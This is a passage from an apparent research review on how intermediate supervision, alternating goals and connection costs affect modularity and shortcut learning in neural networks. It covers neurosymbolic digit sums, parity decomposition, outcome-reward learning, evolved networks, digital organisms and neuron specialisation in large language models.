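All 100 combinations of digits appeared in the training data. Among models that fitted the sums almost perfectly, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in 97% of those trained with DeepProbLog, and in 83% and 100% of those trained with the other two systems. When they forced each digit's output to depend only on that digit, the share fell to zero for all three systems. This restriction can be imposed by using the same network to read both images.

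This is strong evidence that a final-answer loss does not produce digit readers by itself. The networks usually failed to read the digits even though the designer had supplied the adder and two places for them. Separation had to happen first, and it led to correct sub-answers.

Even built-in separation wasn't enough when the training data left out most of the pairs. In a second experiment, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives the F1 score for the digits, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits about equally often.

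| Added to the loss on the sum | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digit labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The same networks scored between 82 and 99 on the sums, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the problem. The failure of the digit labels is more surprising, because only one mapping fits correct labels for every digit. Either the labels were incomplete or training failed to fit them.

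A second final answer can sometimes replace the sub-labels. In a task with only three different pairs of digits, networks that learned only the sum scored about zero on the digits, while networks that had to give both the sum and the product scored 98 or more. The sum and product of two numbers determine them up to their order, so far fewer shortcuts can produce both answers.

### How many sub-labels are enough

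*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses one labelled image per digit to resolve the ambiguity left by the sums. Ten labels can be enough because they are needed only to show what each digit looks like, and the sums provide the rest of the training.

Other tasks need more. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) showed that labels on sub-answers can greatly reduce the number of shortcuts, but that ruling out all of them takes a lot of labelling. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) derived bounds on the number of labels needed. In favourable cases, this number grows only logarithmically with problem size. For example, if each label ruled out half of the remaining mappings, ten labels would reduce about a thousand mappings to one. In the worst case, the bound is one label for every ambiguous sub-answer.

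It can also be hard to tell whether a task needs labels. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large task. A simple check is to look for two sub-answers that can be swapped without changing any final answer. Finding such a pair proves that a shortcut exists, but a task with no such pair may still have other shortcuts.

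All these results assume the designer knows the combining rule. Marconato and colleagues also expect shortcuts in systems that learn the rule and in fully neural models with few sub-labels. An ordinary network trained on the digit sum is one of these fully neural models.

### Hints for a puzzle about shapes

Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, designed a task that seemed almost impossible to learn without intermediate labels. Each image contains three small shapes, which may be rotated or doubled in size, and the network has to classify whether all three are of the same kind. Their network had two levels. The lower level applied the same weights to each of 64 patches of the image and produced 11 outputs per patch, enough for ten shapes and an empty patch. The upper level combined these outputs into a yes or no.

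Gülçehre and Bengio used hints to train the lower level to name the shape in each patch, and then trained the upper level on its outputs. For comparison, they trained both levels together on the final answer without hints. Random guessing would get the final answer right half the time.

| Training images | Test accuracy with hints | Test accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 69.3% | 51.4% |
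| 40,000 | 96.9% | 64.0% |
| 80,000 | 99.99% | 87.6% |

The networks without hints made no errors on their training images at any of the three sizes, but their solutions, like shortcuts, didn't carry over to new images. A larger network without hints reached 93.3% on 80,000 images after an extensive search for good settings. Standard networks without the two levels stayed at about 50%.

The comparison in the table changes two things at once, because the networks with hints also trained their levels separately. In another experiment, Gülçehre and Bengio trained both levels together on a combined loss,

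λ × (loss on the shapes) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the final answer).

They started with λ = 1, so that only the shapes counted, and lowered it to 0.1 over 10,000 updates. The network learned faster than the same network without hints, which again fitted its training images but did badly on new ones.

A third experiment is relevant to Bushnaq's objection. Gülçehre and Bengio trained a network with hints for one pass through 40,000 images, after which it still got 39% of the test images wrong. They then removed the hints and continued with the final-answer loss alone. Within 18 more passes, the network made no errors on the test images. In the main experiment, one pass had been enough for the lower level to learn the shapes, so this network probably began the second stage with a good lower level and a poor upper level. If the final-answer loss damaged the lower level, the damage didn't last. The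 evidence is indirect because they didn't report how well the lower level named shapes during training.

Later work showed that the hints weren't necessary. In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) trained a small generic network on only the final answers and solved the task completely with 486,000 images. With the original 80,000 images, the error was 1%. They used newer training methods, including normalisation, and about 98.5% fewer parameters than the earlier large network. So the original failure was largely due to the training methods of the time.

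Better methods didn't remove the difficulty altogether. Ramapuram and Webb made a harder task, in which a network must decide whether the eight symbols in an image can be sorted into matching pairs. No conventional network exceeded 92% accuracy after training on 100 million images. They also designed a network that adds up evidence for each type of symbol across the whole image, and it reached 100%, still without labels for the symbols.

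### Parity, one pair at a time

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate labels make an exponential difference for some tasks. In their main example, the network receives d bits and has to output the parity of half of them, without being told which half.

The intermediate labels break the parity calculation into a tree. The first labels give the parity of the relevant bits two at a time, the next combine these results in pairs, and so on up to the answer. With 32 input bits, 16 are relevant, and the tree has 15 steps including the last. Without the intermediate labels, a network has to find the right set of 16 bits among about 600 million possibilities, whereas with them each of the first steps depends on just one of 496 possible pairs.

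The network writes these results one after another, and each becomes part of its input for the next step. During training it receives the correct earlier results, but during testing it has to use its own. The chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of each step's chance of error when given correct earlier results. If that chance is 0.1% for each of the 15 steps, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

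The theorem concerns a sufficiently wide, simple recurrent network in which only the recurrent weights are trained. With the intermediate labels, the number of updates it needs grows as a power of d, but without them its error stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d. The result without intermediate labels applies to gradient descent on the whole set of examples, and Wies and colleagues note that updates on small samples can learn parity from specially chosen starting weights. They also extended the result with intermediate labels to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the labels cover each elementary step of the calculation.

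A transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model, made no progress on 32 bits in more than two million steps of training without the labels, but it learned the task easily with them. The researchers counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 60%, though accuracy usually rose above 95% soon afterwards.

The labels in this experiment reveal much of the solution, because anyone who can supply the parity of each relevant pair already knows which bits matter. Wies and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of labels would help as much, since their proof needs more labels as d grows.

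### Rewarding only the outcome

Language models often write out their intermediate steps, and developers can train them on worked solutions or reward them only for a correct final answer. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on written-out calculations raised accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%. Rewarding only the final answer requires no worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the texts that led to correct answers.

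Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed when this leads a model to take the right intermediate steps. Their simplified model already has a set of skills, and at each step it chooses one of them to produce the next piece of text. For each possible choice at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio

ρ = P(success if the model makes this choice) / P(success if it makes another).

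If a choice leads to success 60% of the time and the alternatives 40% of the time, ρ is 1.5. On average, training makes a choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1.

Training succeeds if the correct choice at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some fixed α above zero, and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1. Both conditions must hold for the starting model and for any model that makes the correct choices at least as often. The number of updates needed then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A task meets these conditions if each wrong choice halves the chance of success, whatever the other choices are. The ratio for a correct choice is then at least 2, however long the solution is.

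Parity is at the other extreme. A correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too, so for a model that starts out choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1). With 32 bits that is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Barzilai and colleagues also constructed a tiny task on which training can leave the model permanently with a wrong solution. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model has to write two more numbers, each 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice always succeeds, writing 2 twice succeeds only if the prompt was 1, and mixtures always fail. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. A first 1 then leads to success with probability p, and a first 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio of these probabilities is 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only if p is above one third. At p = 0.4 the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, and training moves the model towards always writing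 1, which always succeeds. At p = 0.3 they are 0.3 and 0.35, and the model ends up always writing 2 and succeeding half the time.

This is Bushnaq's objection in a clean form. Training suppresses a correct first step because the second step is usually wrong. Rewarding the first step itself would remove the problem. But the analysis assumes that the skills already exist and that changing the choice at one step doesn't disturb the others, so it can't show how separate skills form. Barzilai and colleagues argue that real reasoning tasks are closer to the favourable case than to parity, since a language model can often recover from a mistaken step. They leave measuring the ratio in a real model to future work.

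They also mention a 2025 theoretical comparison by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, who showed that in some settings learning from outcome rewards is harder than learning from step-level supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the text. Parity must lie outside those settings, at least if difficulty means the number of training steps. The result suggests that step-level rewards may often make learning easier without being essential.

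### Readable sub-answers and separate parts

A network trained with intermediate labels may report both digits and their sum correctly and still be mixed inside. In the two-unit linear network from the discussion of breadth, the loss already scores each sub-answer separately, yet the rotated versions, which are mixed, fit it perfectly. Intermediate losses penalise wrong sub-answers, so they don't penalise these networks, whose sub-answers are all correct.

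In several of the experiments described earlier, every sub-calculation had its own output and loss, which amounts to intermediate supervision without a final step. In the experiment by Csordás and colleagues, the two sums separated almost completely. But the four unrelated functions and the five arithmetic rules stayed largely mixed without noise or a suitable penalty, so labeling each sub-answer doesn't guarantee separation, even in small networks.

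A network can also produce a readable sub-answer without using it to compute the final answer. If the designer attaches the digit labels to an extra output, the network may use one set of weights to name the digits and another to compute the sum. One could test this by changing the internal reading of the left digit from 3 to 4 and checking whether the sum rises by one. The network can't bypass the two readings if they are the adder's only input, but then the designer has built in part of the separation, so it can't all be attributed to the labels.

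The studies that show the clearest benefits don't test for separate parts either. *Knowledge Matters* divided the network into two levels before training. In the theorem of Wies and colleagues, the same recurrent weights carry out every step, so the network learns many sub-calculations, but no weights are specific to any one of them. When a language model writes out its steps, we can read the sub-answers, but the model could have produced them all with the same weights.

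No published study appears to have trained the same network with and without intermediate supervision and compared how modular the results were. The digit-sum task would suit such a study. One could train fully connected networks on the sum alone and on the sum plus both digits, then use masks or ablation to look for separate parts that process each image. A third group could receive labels for a different division of the task, such as the last digit of the sum and whether the sum reaches ten. If the parts matched the labels in each group, the labels would be shaping the structure. If all the labelled networks separated the two images to the same degree, the cause would more likely be the extra outputs or the task itself.

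### What the labels cost

People have to produce the labels, which is laborious for some sub-answers. Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, where the system had to choose actions such as stopping or turning left from 21 yes-or-no facts about the scene. Labels for these facts raised the F1 score on them from 39.4 to 60.5. The labels helped little for left turns because the annotators had marked many of the relevant facts as absent when they were present.

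In the same experiment, the score on the actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2, so improving the sub-answers made the final answer worse. If all the labels are correct and the network is large enough, one set of weights can satisfy both losses. When the labels are wrong or the network can't fit everything, training has to compromise between the two losses. In the digit sum, suppose every label for the left digit is 1 too high, the labels for the right digit and the sum are correct, and μ is 1. By our calculation, the left reader ends up ⅔ too high and the final-answer loss pushes the right reader ⅓ too low, which leaves the sum ⅓ too high.

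Wrong hints may do only limited harm to a language model that can check them against the rest of the problem. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a method that adds intermediate steps to the questions as hints during reinforcement learning, instead of rewarding those steps. A small model scored 54.5 and 91.3 on two measures with correct hints, 52.8 and 90.3 with half of the hints corrupted, and 50.6 and 88.9 with contradictory hints.

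The choice of steps to reveal made a larger difference in the paper's worked example. Revealing the first half of a solution, which left out the crucial fourth step, gave a success rate of 6.2%. Three hints that included that step raised it to 43.8%. A designer who labels only the steps easiest to label may therefore miss the one the network can't find by itself.

The designer also has to choose how to divide the task, as does anyone who rewards digital organisms for simpler functions. Labels for the two digits favour a network that reads digits, even if it would have learned the sum more easily another way. This hardly matters for the digit sum, because people want the digits anyway. But if nobody knows how to divide a task, such as judging whether an argument is sound, the labels might impose a division that suits neither the task nor the network.

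## Simulated evolution

Much of the 2022 team's starting evidence came from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate networks and score each one on the task. Networks that score well are copied more often. Each copy receives a few random changes, and the algorithm never calculates which changes would help. This cycle repeats for thousands of generations.

If the goal stays constant, these algorithms usually produce mixed networks, even when the population starts with a modular solution. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains this with the counting argument discussed earlier, and adds that mixed solutions usually score better.

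### Alternating goals

Kashtan and Alon reported a way round this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). Their networks received images from a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each half of the retina had its own patterns that counted as an object. When the goal was always "L and R", which is true if both halves contain an object, the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", they reportedly became modular, with one group of units for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers.

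A network like this can switch goals with a small change. Suppose each half outputs +1 for an object and −1 for none, and the final unit adds the two outputs to a constant of −1. If a total of zero or more counts as true, the unit computes "and". Changing the constant to 0 makes it compute "or". A mixed network might need changes to many weights to do the same.

Kashtan and Alon also evolved logic circuits, again with goals that shared sub-calculations. In one example from Kashtan and colleagues, a constant goal produced a non-modular circuit of 10 gates, while switching the goal every 20 generations produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules. Populations with alternating goals also found a perfect solution in fewer generations. This speedup grew with the difficulty of the task, increasing about fivefold when a task took ten times as long under a constant goal. Alternating between goals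 with no sub-calculations in common usually produced neither modules nor faster evolution.

### The failed replication

The 2022 team tried to repeat only the neural-network experiment, which was easier to program than the circuits. They used a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce, then tried other rules, mutation rates and population sizes. Their networks were mixed under both constant and alternating goals. The team planned a closer replication, but argued that an effect as general as the one claimed shouldn't depend on such details.

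Kashtan and Alon had suggested that repeatedly switching goals guides a population to a region where good solutions for both goals lie close together, and that this region seems to correspond to modular networks. The 2022 team came to doubt the link to modular networks. Some mixed networks might, by chance, need even fewer changes than a modular one to go from "and" to "or", and repeating the same switch could select exactly those networks. The team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same sub-calculations and never using a goal twice, so that no network could become tuned to one switch. They hadn't yet tested this, and they acknowledged that their set-up might be unable to find modular solutions.

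Other results make the tuning explanation less likely to hold in general. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) found that alternating goals increased modularity on the retina task, though the effect was weaker when the goal changed slowly. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* also notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail with other types of network. The 2022 failure is therefore better evidence that the effect is fragile than that it doesn't exist.

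It is also unclear which changes of goal should count as modular. Under the 2022 team's definition, a change is modular if there are two networks, one that does well on each goal, whose weights differ only in one module. A commenter pointed out that a large network may need only 10% of its weights for either goal. Changing only that 10% would then be enough to switch goals, so every pair of goals would qualify. The team agreed that this was a problem.

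### A version with equations

The model that Kashtan and colleagues solved is closer to gradient descent because it has no random mutations. A single layer of weights converts inputs to outputs, and the weights move in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Fitness falls with the squared error and with ε times the sum of the squared weights, so raising it this way is the same as gradient descent on squared error with weight decay.

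Suppose the goal is to output (1, 1) when the input is (1, 1). The modular solution connects each output only to its own input, with a weight of 1, and its squared weights add up to 2. A mixed solution in which all four weights are ½ gives the same output, but its squared weights add up to only 1. If the goal stays constant, weight decay therefore favours the mixed solution.

Now this goal alternates with a second one, which is to output (1, −1) when the input is (1, −1). The mixed solution outputs (0, 0) for the new input, but the modular solution is right for both goals. If the goals alternate quickly, the weights settle very close to the modular solution, and they settle sooner. With ε at 0.01, the slowest part of the learning has a rate of 0.02 under a constant goal and, by our calculation, 2.02 under rapid alternation.

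Alternating between the goals isn't essential, because they act as two training examples, and ordinary gradient descent on both at once would find the same weights. Kashtan and colleagues describe the second goal as extra information. The model also has no hidden layer. With one, the network could mix the inputs and then undo the mixing, like the two-unit linear network discussed earlier. So the model explains how more varied data can rule out unwanted links between inputs and outputs, but not why hidden units would separate.

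### A cost for connections

Clune and colleagues proposed that modularity might arise from a penalty on connections, even if the goal never changes. They evolved networks on "L and R" for 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population and 50 runs for each condition. One condition selected for correct answers alone, and the other also favoured short total wiring. To give correct answers more weight, the algorithm considered wiring in only a randomly chosen quarter of its comparisons. Similar penalties can also separate parts under gradient descent.

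| Result on "L and R" | With connection cost | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 56% | 0% |
| Runs with one unit giving the exact answer for each half | 39% | 0% |
| Median share of correct answers | 100% | 98% |

The third row is the best evidence of separate functions because it identifies units that compute the two sub-answers. Even with the cost, most runs didn't produce such a pair. Q is less informative because the cost also raised it, though by less, on a task that needs all eight pixels together. Part of the increase therefore comes from sparse wiring rather than the structure of the task.

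Several controls support the role of connection cost. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, but neither a random second score nor mutations that removed connections ten times as often as they added them did so. Clune and colleagues also searched for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found perfect ones throughout the range. Selecting only for correct answers therefore did not favor modular networks, but the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

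They then took perfect networks from each condition and changed the goal once. Going from "and" to "or" took a median of 3 generations for networks evolved with the cost and 65 for those evolved without it. The opposite change took 12 and 222.5 generations, respectively. In a modular network, changing one constant in the final unit can be enough to switch goals. We calculate from the mutation rates that about 20 of every 1,000 copies would receive that change in each generation, although most of those copies would also receive other changes.

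The 2022 team saw this as support for their view that modular networks cope better with unfamiliar changes, even if a mixed network can be tuned to a familiar one. But the experiment compares networks evolved under different conditions, not modular and mixed networks within the same condition. The networks evolved with the cost also had fewer connections, so they may have been faster partly because they had fewer weights to adjust.

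### Digital organisms

None of these experiments rewarded a network for getting one half of the retina right. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested the effect of such rewards, using computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs that couldn't perform any logic function. A program that evolved one of nine functions ran faster and so left more copies.

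The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. This is the earlier two-arrow task, repeated for 32 pairs of bits. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 if both bits are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU needs at least five NAND operations. Performing it multiplied a program's speed by 32, while performing simpler functions multiplied the speed by 2 to 16.

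| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested an average of about 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million for those rewarded for every function. They therefore didn't fail for lack of attempts. The middle row covers 36 choices of which functions to leave unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once under each. Some simpler functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve, but no particular one had to be.

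Lenski and colleagues chose a function that could be built from other useful ones. They answered the suspicion that this "stacked the deck" by arguing that evolutionary theory requires exactly that. Barton and Zuidema's (2003) commentary on the experiment, *Evolution*, likewise attributes the evolution of EQU to the series of rewarded steps leading up to it.

The rewards allowed EQU to evolve, but not as a separate part. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. They disabled each instruction in turn and found that EQU depended on 35, and that 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. EQU and the simpler functions were therefore not functionally modular by the definition used here.

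In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that first produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. Selection could still favour the change, because a program that lost AND's fourfold speed bonus but gained EQU ran eight times faster overall. Rewarding a sub-calculation therefore doesn't guarantee that the part performing it survives when a larger reward becomes available.

### The eye

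Lenski and colleagues introduce their experiment with Darwin's concern about organs such as the eye, which are too complex to appear all at once. Their results support the main point of McDougall's comparison with the early eye, because EQU evolved only when simpler functions were also rewarded.

The experiment supports his digit proposal less directly. Programs earned rewards for simpler functions only when they output the results, not when they computed a correct intermediate value on the way to EQU. Unlike a designer who supplies digit labels, the researchers also didn't have to know the right route in advance, because programs could build EQU from many different sets of simpler functions.

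The analogy also doesn't explain why an eye would have separate parts. As a light detector gradually becomes an image-forming eye, it may keep its old structure, modify it or use it for several purposes. In the programs, new functions mostly reused old instructions. If eyes evolved in the same way, rewarding brightness detection would explain how evolution produced them but not why they would be modular.

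### What carries over to gradient descent

The programs rewarded only for EQU failed, but that doesn't mean a network trained only on digit sums will fail. A program earned nothing for EQU unless all 32 bits were right, whereas squared error falls whenever the network's output gets slightly closer to the correct sum. Rewarding only EQU is more like reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer.

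Bushnaq's objection applies to evolution too, since selection depends on the performance of the whole network. But in Clune and colleagues' experiments, a typical copy differed from its parent in only a few weights. Most copies leave any given small part unchanged, and copies that damage it tend to score worse and disappear, unless the damage compensates for a fault elsewhere. A step of gradient descent usually changes nearly every weight, including those in parts that already work.

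Random variation also exaggerates the benefit of needing few changes. If a new goal requires changes to ten particular weights, and each has a 1% chance of mutating, all ten will change together in one copy in 10²⁰. Gradient descent can adjust all ten in a single step. Modular networks might still adapt faster under gradient descent, but we can't assume the difference will be anywhere near as large as 3 generations versus 65.

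Evolution by mutation can also pass through harmful changes, which gradient descent normally can't. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. In one of them, that mutation cut fitness by more than half. Barton and Zuidema note that such pairs of mutations were common partly because the mutation rate was so high, and would be unlikely in most real organisms.

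The networks were tiny, and Clune and colleagues' retina network had at most 23 units and 129 adjustable numbers. It received all 256 possible images in every generation. Mixed solutions in such small networks fit Bushnaq's conjecture about the number of interactions, but testing it would require larger networks for comparison. The 2022 team planned to train an image network on pairs of MNIST digits while alternating between operations such as addition and subtraction, but put the plan on hold when the retina replication failed.

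Evolution acts on populations, so if modular networks adapt faster after a change, their descendants can replace those of mixed networks, even if both had perfect scores before the change. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* studies how extinctions, which also act on populations, affect the modularity of evolved networks. Neither process can occur when gradient descent trains a single network.

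## Specialisation inside large language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Good predictions can require grammar, arithmetic and guesses about what people want, but nobody specifies the sub-calculations. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's information with thousands of units, usually called neurons.

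In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues looked for separate sets of neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because each relies on a different network in the human brain.

### Attribution patching

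Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To test whether a neuron matters for this choice, one could run the first prompt, give the neuron the activity it has on the second prompt, and see how much the model's preference for "are" weakens. Repeating this for more than a million neurons would take too long, so Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which estimates all the results at once:

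1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activity at the last token before the answer.
2. Calculate the lead of "are" over "is", which is the difference between the scores the model gives them.
3. Use backpropagation to find how fast this lead changes with each neuron's activity.
4. For each neuron, multiply this rate by the difference between its activity on the two prompts.

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the lead. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1, so swapping its activity should cut the lead by about 1. A neuron that detects plurals but doesn't affect the verb scores 0, and so does one that affects the verb but is equally active on both prompts. The estimate is exact only if the lead changes linearly with the neuron's activity.

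Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model.

### Different neurons for different kinds of task

The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. By our calculation, two lists of 1,311 neurons would share about 300 neurons at 12.9% overlap and 76 at 3.0%. Two random lists would share one or two, so even tasks from different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance.

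The contrast is strongest among the most important neurons. For the top 0.05%, overlap was 5.4 times higher within domains than across them, but for the top 5% it was only 1.4 times higher. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because larger sets of neurons overlap more by chance.

Han and colleagues used ablation to test whether the models use these neurons. They ran the model on one task while giving the neurons listed for another task the activities they would have had on the other prompt in the pair. A pair counted as correct only if the model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one for both prompts, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

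| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The overall figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

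This kind of ablation removes a neuron's contribution and also supplies evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activity. Accuracy within the domain then fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for the other two domains, compared with 0.6 points across domains. The neurons were still selective, but the model could do most of the tasks without them.

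The six models give little support to Bushnaq's conjecture that larger networks are more modular. Overlap was 3.5 times higher within domains than across them in the smallest model, 4.3 times in the largest, and 5.9 times in a model with 32 billion weights. The comparison is a weak test because the models also differed in their training data and design.

### Checks for wording and method

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, and this alone might make their lists overlap. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model (124 million weights). It got 77% of the language pairs right but only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. The scores in the other domains are below chance because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts. Overlap was 2.7 times higher within domains than across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio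 fell to 1.6, which was borderline statistically significant.

So applying the method to these prompts doesn't always produce four well-separated domains. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in size as well as ability, and attribution patching has little to measure when a model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. Untrained copies of the large models would be a useful additional control.

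The researchers also measured the similarity of the prompts directly, using four measures of wording and meaning. They sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap, did the same with each prompt measure, and compared the groups with the four domains. The comparison score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best prompt measure, based on a network that represents whole sentences, scored 0.39.

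In a further analysis that controlled for similarity, belonging to the same domain still predicted higher overlap. The coefficient was 0.14 with the sentence network and between 0.38 and 0.47 with the cruder measures of similarity. Similar meaning therefore doesn't explain all of the overlap, but it may explain a substantial part. The prompts also had similar formats, and seven of the nine physical tasks shared one template.

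*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for grouping neurons without predefined domains. When the method divided the neurons of a model with about 3 billion weights into 10, 15 or 20 groups, groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared each time. With 20 groups, programming split into narrower groups, such as analysing and debugging code. The number of modules depends partly on how finely the researcher divides the network.

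### Grammar tasks that share little

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) similarly compared five formal tasks, which involve grammar and word meanings, with five functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can do the task when the rest of the model receives misleading activity. They ranked the connections with a more accurate version of attribution patching that calculates the rate of change at several points between the two prompts. They kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, the circuits contained between 0.7%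 and 3% of all connections.

Two formal circuits typically overlapped by 15%, and a formal and a functional circuit by 11%, so the formal tasks didn't rely on one common grammar circuit. Every circuit included all the MLPs, but excluding the connections common to all tasks only reduced the typical overlap from 11% to 10%.

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they tested how well the circuit for one task performed another. On a scale where the full model scores 1, formal circuits typically scored 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits scored 0.14 on other functional tasks. Across the two kinds, the typical scores were 0.01 and 0.05. The circuits therefore did better on tasks of their own kind, although they recovered little of the full model's performance even there.

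The choice of tasks may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because averaging over many near-duplicate tasks can make a domain look more unified than it is. Three of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used were versions of the same grammatical rule, and eight of the formal reasoning tasks were arithmetic with different operations, lengths or notation. In Hanna and colleagues' study, too, near-duplicate tasks had the most circuitry in common. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country from its capital overlapped by 43%.

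### Kinds of task and steps of a task

A network with separate neurons for arithmetic and grammar is specialised by kind of task. The digit sum example is about whether a network also separates the steps within one task. A language model asked for the capital of the country whose flag shows a maple leaf might identify Canada and then recall Ottawa. Both steps use knowledge of the world, so the model could have separate neurons for world knowledge without separating the two steps.

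Researchers could test for separate steps by changing the model's internal record of the country from Canada to Japan and checking whether the answer becomes Tokyo. They could also remove the neurons that identify countries from their flags and check whether the model can still name those countries' capitals.

Some of the tasks in Han and colleagues' study have several steps, such as calculating 149 + 577 + 205. But they made one list of neurons for the whole calculation, so their results can't show whether the model separates the first addition from the second. They also recorded activity only at the last token before the answer. If the model added the first two numbers earlier in the prompt, the neurons responsible might not be on the list.

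One of their examples comes closer to testing steps. They asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Switching off the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the physics right, while switching off the physical reasoning neurons left the answer grammatical but made its conclusions wrong. So expressing an answer and working it out can fail separately. But this was a single example, and the researchers had to switch off the top 5% of neurons to make the effects visible.

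### Shared calculations in a small transformer

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied more closely related tasks. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights to edit strings of symbols. Copying "A B C" gives "A B C", repeating it gives "A B C A B C", and echoing it gives "A B C C". They then froze the model and trained a mask for each operation, as in the weight-mask studies of small networks, but these masks switched off neurons' outputs instead of weights. Switching off a neuron fixed its output at its average value.

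The circuits for echoing a string, repeating it, and swapping its first and last symbols could also copy fairly well. The copying circuit was the smallest and was mostly contained in the others, but it couldn't repeat a string, even though repeating is copying twice. This suggests that the operations share a copying calculation and that repeating needs something extra, perhaps a way to start again at the beginning.

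This is more sharing than Csordás and colleagues found for two sums. The difference may arise because all the editing operations use the same inputs and outputs, so they need less routing.

The overlap between circuits is weaker evidence of sharing. Most pairs overlapped by 20% to 30%, but the circuits were large, and the largest kept 39% of the neurons' outputs. Two random sets that each contained a third of the outputs would overlap by 20%.

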